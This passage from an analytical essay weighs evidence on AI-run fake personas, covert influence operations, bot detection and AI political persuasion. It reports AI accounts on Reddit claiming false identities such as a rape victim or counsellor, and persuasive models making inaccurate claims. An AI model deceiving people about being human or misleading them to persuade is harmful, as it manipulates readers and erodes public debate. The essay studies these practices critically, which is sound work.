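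The last point seems right, and the critics' broadest conclusion does go beyond their evidence. But the reply does little to support the 2016 estimate, which relied on a detector that scored accounts one at a time. The wider definition doesn't help Schneier's argument either, because it counts real people as bots, such as a doctor who uses scheduling software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had also checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer flagged at the high threshold, and found automation in only one, who had linked her Facebook and Twitter accounts. Cresci and colleagues themselves say that bot detection is "nowhere near" solved, that studies disagree about whether bots play a large part in spreading disinformation, and that researchers should always check a sample of results by hand.

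So Schneier extrapolated a trend whose starting level was much less certain than he thought. Bots existed on Twitter in 2016, but neither headline figure is good evidence of how much they wrote.

### AI personas in real use

People ran fake personas by hand before software could do it. Kazemi describes the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with 400 to 500 employees in 2015, where a small team of writers ran believable personas that occasionally slipped in propaganda. Schneier expected machines to do almost exactly this.

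By 2023 language models were writing posts for real bot accounts. Fox8-23, a public collection of tweets from such accounts, is now one of the standard tests for new bot detectors. Since 2023, much of the best evidence has come from OpenAI, which can see what its customers ask ChatGPT to do instead of having to guess which accounts are fake.

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covered comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines, and attempts at covert influence with possible links to Russia and Iran. The October edition connected an influence operation that its rival Anthropic had exposed to an operator OpenAI had already caught in 2024, so a ban by one company evidently had not stopped that operator.

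In February 2026, OpenAI listed several covert operations in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and noted that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. One user was a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had it edit status reports on a wider set of operations, and OpenAI took these reports as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

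The case closest to Schneier's forecast is in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). The operators invented US residents and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer to make content critical of the country. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts, produce code for managing accounts on several platforms, tidy up lists of usernames and links, and polish their work reports. The work reports were presumably for managers, so the operation appears to have been run by staff using AI tools rather than by personas acting on their own.

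Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on a group of accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. The operators were building up the institute's reputation rather than filling a debate with ordinary-looking citizens.

Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, described the pattern as "new tools to do the same old job" in WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*. He gave the example of a Chinese operation that now uses AI to generate posts it would once have written by hand.

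Several campaigns appeared before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026:

- On 18 September the New York Times reported that Russia had begun new operations that included AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026).
- In October two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees blamed Russia for a campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) described its fake videos, in which celebrities urged people not to vote for Democrats.
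- At the end of October the research firm Graphika found accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that posed as American voters. It attributed them to Spamouflage, an influence campaign linked to China, as reported in ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

Of these, only the Spamouflage accounts resemble what Schneier described. A fake video of a famous person uses a real identity and needs no posting history. Even the Spamouflage accounts, which pose as voters, may not be AI personas, since employees could be writing their posts.

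These cases confirm the part of Schneier's prediction about foreign operators. They provide much less evidence about how many personas there were or how many people paid attention to them. A company can only report on its own customers. An operator who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves no record with any company, so the cases that come to light may be those of careless operators.

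### The warning about swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers and public figures, including Menczer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa, published a new version of the forecast in *Science*. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they go, need very little human supervision and can operate across platforms.

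Schneier's personas already had lasting identities, but each could chat independently of the others. A swarm mainly adds coordination and learning, since its members would compare results and copy what works.

Schroeder and colleagues say they separate documented trends from projections. They document deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit and is probably aimed at the software that collects training text for language models. Both use automation for propaganda, but neither is a swarm as they define it.

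Schroeder and colleagues' main example from before generative AI is the Internet Research Agency, whose reach was narrow. On Twitter in 2016, just 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. They attribute some of the operation's limits to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI could remove. This is plausible, but Schneier made the same kind of argument in 2020, and cheaper labour would not by itself put the posts in front of the other 99 percent of users.

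According to the forecasts, one operator could run thousands of personas, make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, and harass a journalist or politician with what seems like spontaneous public anger. Schroeder and colleagues call these forecasts "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms select posts, sell advertising and moderate content.

One prediction describes how AI personas could drown out human speech. If AI posts fill the feeds, platforms may start to favour accounts with many followers, verification badges or existing fame. Ordinary people would then lose their audience even if hardly anyone read the AI posts. This is still only a forecast, but it is a better mechanism than sheer volume because it works on a network where software selects what each user sees.

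### Why the amount of AI text is a poor guide

The internet contains much more AI-written text than it did in 2020. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) tested almost half a million English-language web pages from the past five years with a detector called Open Pangram. In the sample from July 2026, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was more than a third.

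The detector's errors probably account for a small part of this. In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released, it flagged about 1 percent of pages on .com addresses, and most of those were presumably false positives. By January 2026 it flagged more than 9 percent.

But Pew counted pages, not AI personas. A shop can use a model to write thousands of product descriptions without creating a persona. The count also includes pages that AI had substantially edited, so it would include a page where someone had a chatbot rewrite their sincere opinion. The differences between domains fit with commercial use, since the share was about twice as high on .com pages as on .org pages and around 1 percent on .edu and .gov pages. The Pravda network could also add many pages to such a count without adding any fake personas to a debate.

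A persona that chats about gardening and mentions politics once a month produces very little text, so a thousand of them would hardly register in a survey like Pew's.

### Detection, identity checks and disclosure

Some recent results look like evidence against Schneier's expectation that disguise would stay ahead of detection. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines an account's profile, its pattern of activity and signs of AI writing in its posts. The detector was right about 98.5 percent of the time on Fox8-23 and 97.5 percent on a second set of accounts from a simulation.

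These scores come from known bots, but a platform needs to find unknown ones. The earlier arithmetic also still applies. If a detector correctly classifies 98 percent of bots and 98 percent of people, and one account in a hundred is a bot, only about a third of the accounts it flags will be bots. A review by Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, found similarly varied results. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent in some experiments, but up to 29.6 percent of AI-driven bots escaped detection in others.

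People aren't good at spotting bots either. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots that adapted their behaviour. Of 225 recruits, 86 took an active part and reported accounts they suspected. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44 on a measure that combines the share of bots a person finds with the share of their accusations that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Combining people's reports with software worked better than either alone. However, the experiment was small, and most of the recruits were young men with degrees.

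Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination between accounts, with public audits, to make swarms more expensive to run, though they don't expect detection to be foolproof. This approach produces false positives, because many people in a real protest movement also post similar things at once. On the whole, Schneier's prediction has held up for outsiders who look at one account at a time. It is less clear whether it holds for companies that can see server records or a customer's requests to a model.

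Proof-of-personhood schemes avoid the guessing by giving each person one digital credential, which shows a website that a human is behind the account without revealing who. In principle this answers Schneier's objection that identity checks would destroy anonymity. It does not fully answer his other objection, that fraudsters already use real people's names, because people can sell or lend their credentials. The schemes could limit how many accounts one operator controls, but only if platforms required everyone to use them, including people who lack suitable documents or don't trust the issuer.

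Schneier thought only people who were already honest would follow disclosure rules, and cases since then mostly support him. The operators OpenAI caught in Russia and China were deliberately hiding, and California's disclosure law largely can't reach them. That law also covers only accounts that are almost entirely automated, so an employee who edits and publishes posts drafted by a model could plausibly argue that the account isn't a bot. Schroeder and colleagues would instead pressure platforms by threatening to remove them from app stores or advertising markets if they fail to look for coordinated fake accounts. Platforms are easier to identify and penalize than covert operators.

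## Whether fake personas change minds or drive people out

Schneier's essay does not distinguish between three effects that fake personas could have on readers. The personas could persuade readers, or mislead them about what other people think, so that a fringe opinion looks popular. They could also drive people out of public debate by making them stop posting or stop believing that the strangers they argue with are real.

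A single persona can persuade a reader, but creating the false appearance of a majority takes many personas in the same place. Suspicion of bots can spread even where there are none. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than the other two effects, which makes the forecast harder to test because persuasion worried Schneier least.

### The Russian accounts of 2016

Some of the best evidence on persuasion before AI-written text concerns the Internet Research Agency, whose staff posted as ordinary Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users with 1.2 billion posts from the accounts they followed. The polling firm YouGov questioned the users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers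 identified the Russian posts using lists that Twitter had released.

In this sample, 1 percent of users, only about 15 people, received 70 percent of the Russian posts, and 10 percent received 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

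Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to Russian posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, such as the border wall. For votes, they compared people's actual exposure with a hypothetical campaign in which nobody had a Russian post in their feed. The estimated difference in Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so if they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a shift at the top of that interval would come to about 0.16 points across the electorate, compared with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

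The study could have missed some effects. The researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read. Exposure wasn't random, so people who received many Russian posts may have differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't capture. The count excludes accounts that Twitter never identified and everything on Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian material over two years. Most importantly, the heavily exposed people were largely committed Republicans, so the study provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. It is good evidence that this campaign achieved little on Twitter, but weaker evidence that such campaigns can't work.

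### Conversations with a language model

Conversations with language models can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the initial effect remained.

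Reading a 200-word message also persuaded people, but conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, which puts the message's effect at about seven points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. About 30 percent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 percent on average.

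Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments and 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

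In these experiments, the models normally sent replies of almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a model to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half, close to what the debaters managed, it only tied with debaters who had since trained against it. A persona that instantly answers with 300 words of facts would soon look like a machine. An operator who wants to stay hidden would therefore have to give up much of the advantage, but could still run thousands of personas that each argue about as well as a very good human debater.

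The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the follow-up didn't test that.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge people to sign real petitions in two studies with 14,779 British adults. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign that wants names on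 letters to an agency, as Philip Morris did, may therefore gain more from finding supporters than from changing minds.

### From a paid conversation to a feed

Political scientists divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to chatbots when comparing their cost with that of ordinary campaigning. The Hackenburg experiments mostly measure acceptance. Their participants had joined a paid survey, had agreed to a conversation and, in the contest with human experts, typically spent 14 minutes on it. On a social network, the platform's software has to show a persona's post, and then somebody has to stop scrolling. The people who scroll past probably also have less interest in politics or less patience for a stranger's arguments.

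Suppose a conversation moves opinion by ten points, but only one user in 200 will have it. The average shift across all users is 0.05 points. An operator would then gain more from doubling the audience than from making the conversation 50% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest in the petition study that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all.

However, political argument with a machine can hold people's attention once it has begun. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. A covert persona might also be more persuasive if it passes as a fellow citizen, though the gain may be small. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the study of human experts that research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. If that holds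 up, the disguise is mainly useful for getting into places that would exclude a bot that identified itself.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". According to the team's unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

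According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts also claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team did not ask the users or the moderators for consent, and the forum bans AI-written comments.

The public objections came after the experiment had ended, although some accounts say they stopped it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) dates the researchers' message to the moderators to 17 March 2025, after the posting had ended, and the moderators' announcement to 26 April. The objections did stop publication. The university at first defended the value of the findings, but it later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret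 AI experiment*). The university also gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts.

The team reported that the AI comments earned deltas 18 percent of the time with the personal information, 17 percent without it and 9 percent when a model imitated the forum's style. Ordinary users' comments earned them 3 percent of the time. The AI rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because the team dropped every post that somebody later deleted. If the people who deleted their posts were mostly those the AI had failed to convince, the rates are too high. But even if every dropped post was a failure, the overall rate would be about 6 or 7 percent (assuming three groups of equal size), still roughly twice the rate for ordinary users.

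That average is easy to beat, since it includes hasty comments, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The team's comparison with individual users is more informative, and it ranked the personalised comments above 98 percent of the forum's most successful debaters. But everyone who posts an opinion on r/changemyview has asked for counterarguments, and a delta records a concession at that moment, with no later check on whether the change of mind lasted. The results therefore support the claim that AI personas can argue well in a forum set up for argument, but they are poor evidence about readers who haven't asked for counterarguments.

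The experiment is better evidence on whether people detect AI personas. The team wrote that in four months, on a forum full of practised arguers, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This fits Schneier's prediction that personas would survive scrutiny, although a person had reviewed every comment.

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, and had two people check a sample of the most difficult labels. In 43 percent of the comments, the account claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or nationality. Sixty-five percent appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, whereas earlier studies of the forum had found that most human counterarguments contained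 no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't measure persuasion, so their study can't show whether the invented identities and experiences won any deltas.

### Legislators as readers

Officials are a different audience, because reading letters from strangers is part of their job. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested how American state legislators respond to machine-written mail. As they recount in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then gave these to GPT-3 as examples for writing its own. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's.

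Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, gives the reply rates as 15.4 percent for the AI emails and 17.3 percent for the students'. On gun control and health policy there was practically no difference. On policing, taxes and reproductive rights the AI emails did worse, by up to about four points. (Blackwood also attributes the fake FCC comments of 2017 to language models, which is wrong and shows how easily that precedent grows in the retelling.)

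The experiment compared two kinds of fake email, since the students weren't constituents with a grievance either. It shows that GPT-3 could replace a student writer and get almost as many replies, which supports Schneier's prediction about letters to elected officials. It doesn't show how often legislators spot fakes, because more than four in five emails of both kinds went unanswered for unknown reasons. It also can't settle whether emails swayed the South Coast board, because it measured replies rather than votes.

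Some legislators did notice problems. One email from "Rebecca Johnson" described the sender as a single father, and some legislators said their districts were small enough for them to recognise a false name. Newer models would rarely mismatch a name and a gender, and a campaign can avoid false names by using those of real constituents.

### False majorities and withdrawal

There is much less direct evidence on whether fake crowds change what people think others believe. In the Hackenburg experiments, each participant talked with a single partner. On Reddit, the AI accounts left 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so they hardly ever appeared together. Eady and colleagues came a little closer. They asked respondents how far apart Trump and Clinton stood on the issues and found that exposure made no meaningful difference, but that question is about the candidates, not fellow citizens. The swarms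 paper's warning that personas could make a fringe view look like the majority therefore remains largely untested in these studies. To test it properly, researchers would need to vary how many fake accounts agree with one another and ask readers to estimate public opinion as well as give their own.

The evidence that personas drive people away is mostly testimony. After the Reddit experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader told Retraction Watch that if AI commenters became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". These fears are reasonable, but neither person offered a count of users who had left or stopped posting. Researchers could compare activity on the forum before and after the moderators' announcement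 with activity on similar forums.

It is also uncertain how often people wrongly dismiss each other as bots. Readers in Weiss's study judged about a third of the genuine Medicaid comments to be fake, but they were looking for fakes. People who aren't looking for them would presumably make fewer accusations.

People can become suspicious even without a successful bot campaign. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's operation may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and so to raise doubts about whether the election was legitimate. If they are right, the inflated bot counts of those years could have done some of the same damage, however many bots there really were.

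The clearest signs that people are listening less come from government, such as the European Commission's caution about the tobacco responses. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and to rely more on polls and town meetings. Polls reach people who would never write a letter, but they leave no room for the detailed objections a well-informed letter can contain. Town meetings favour people who have the evening free.
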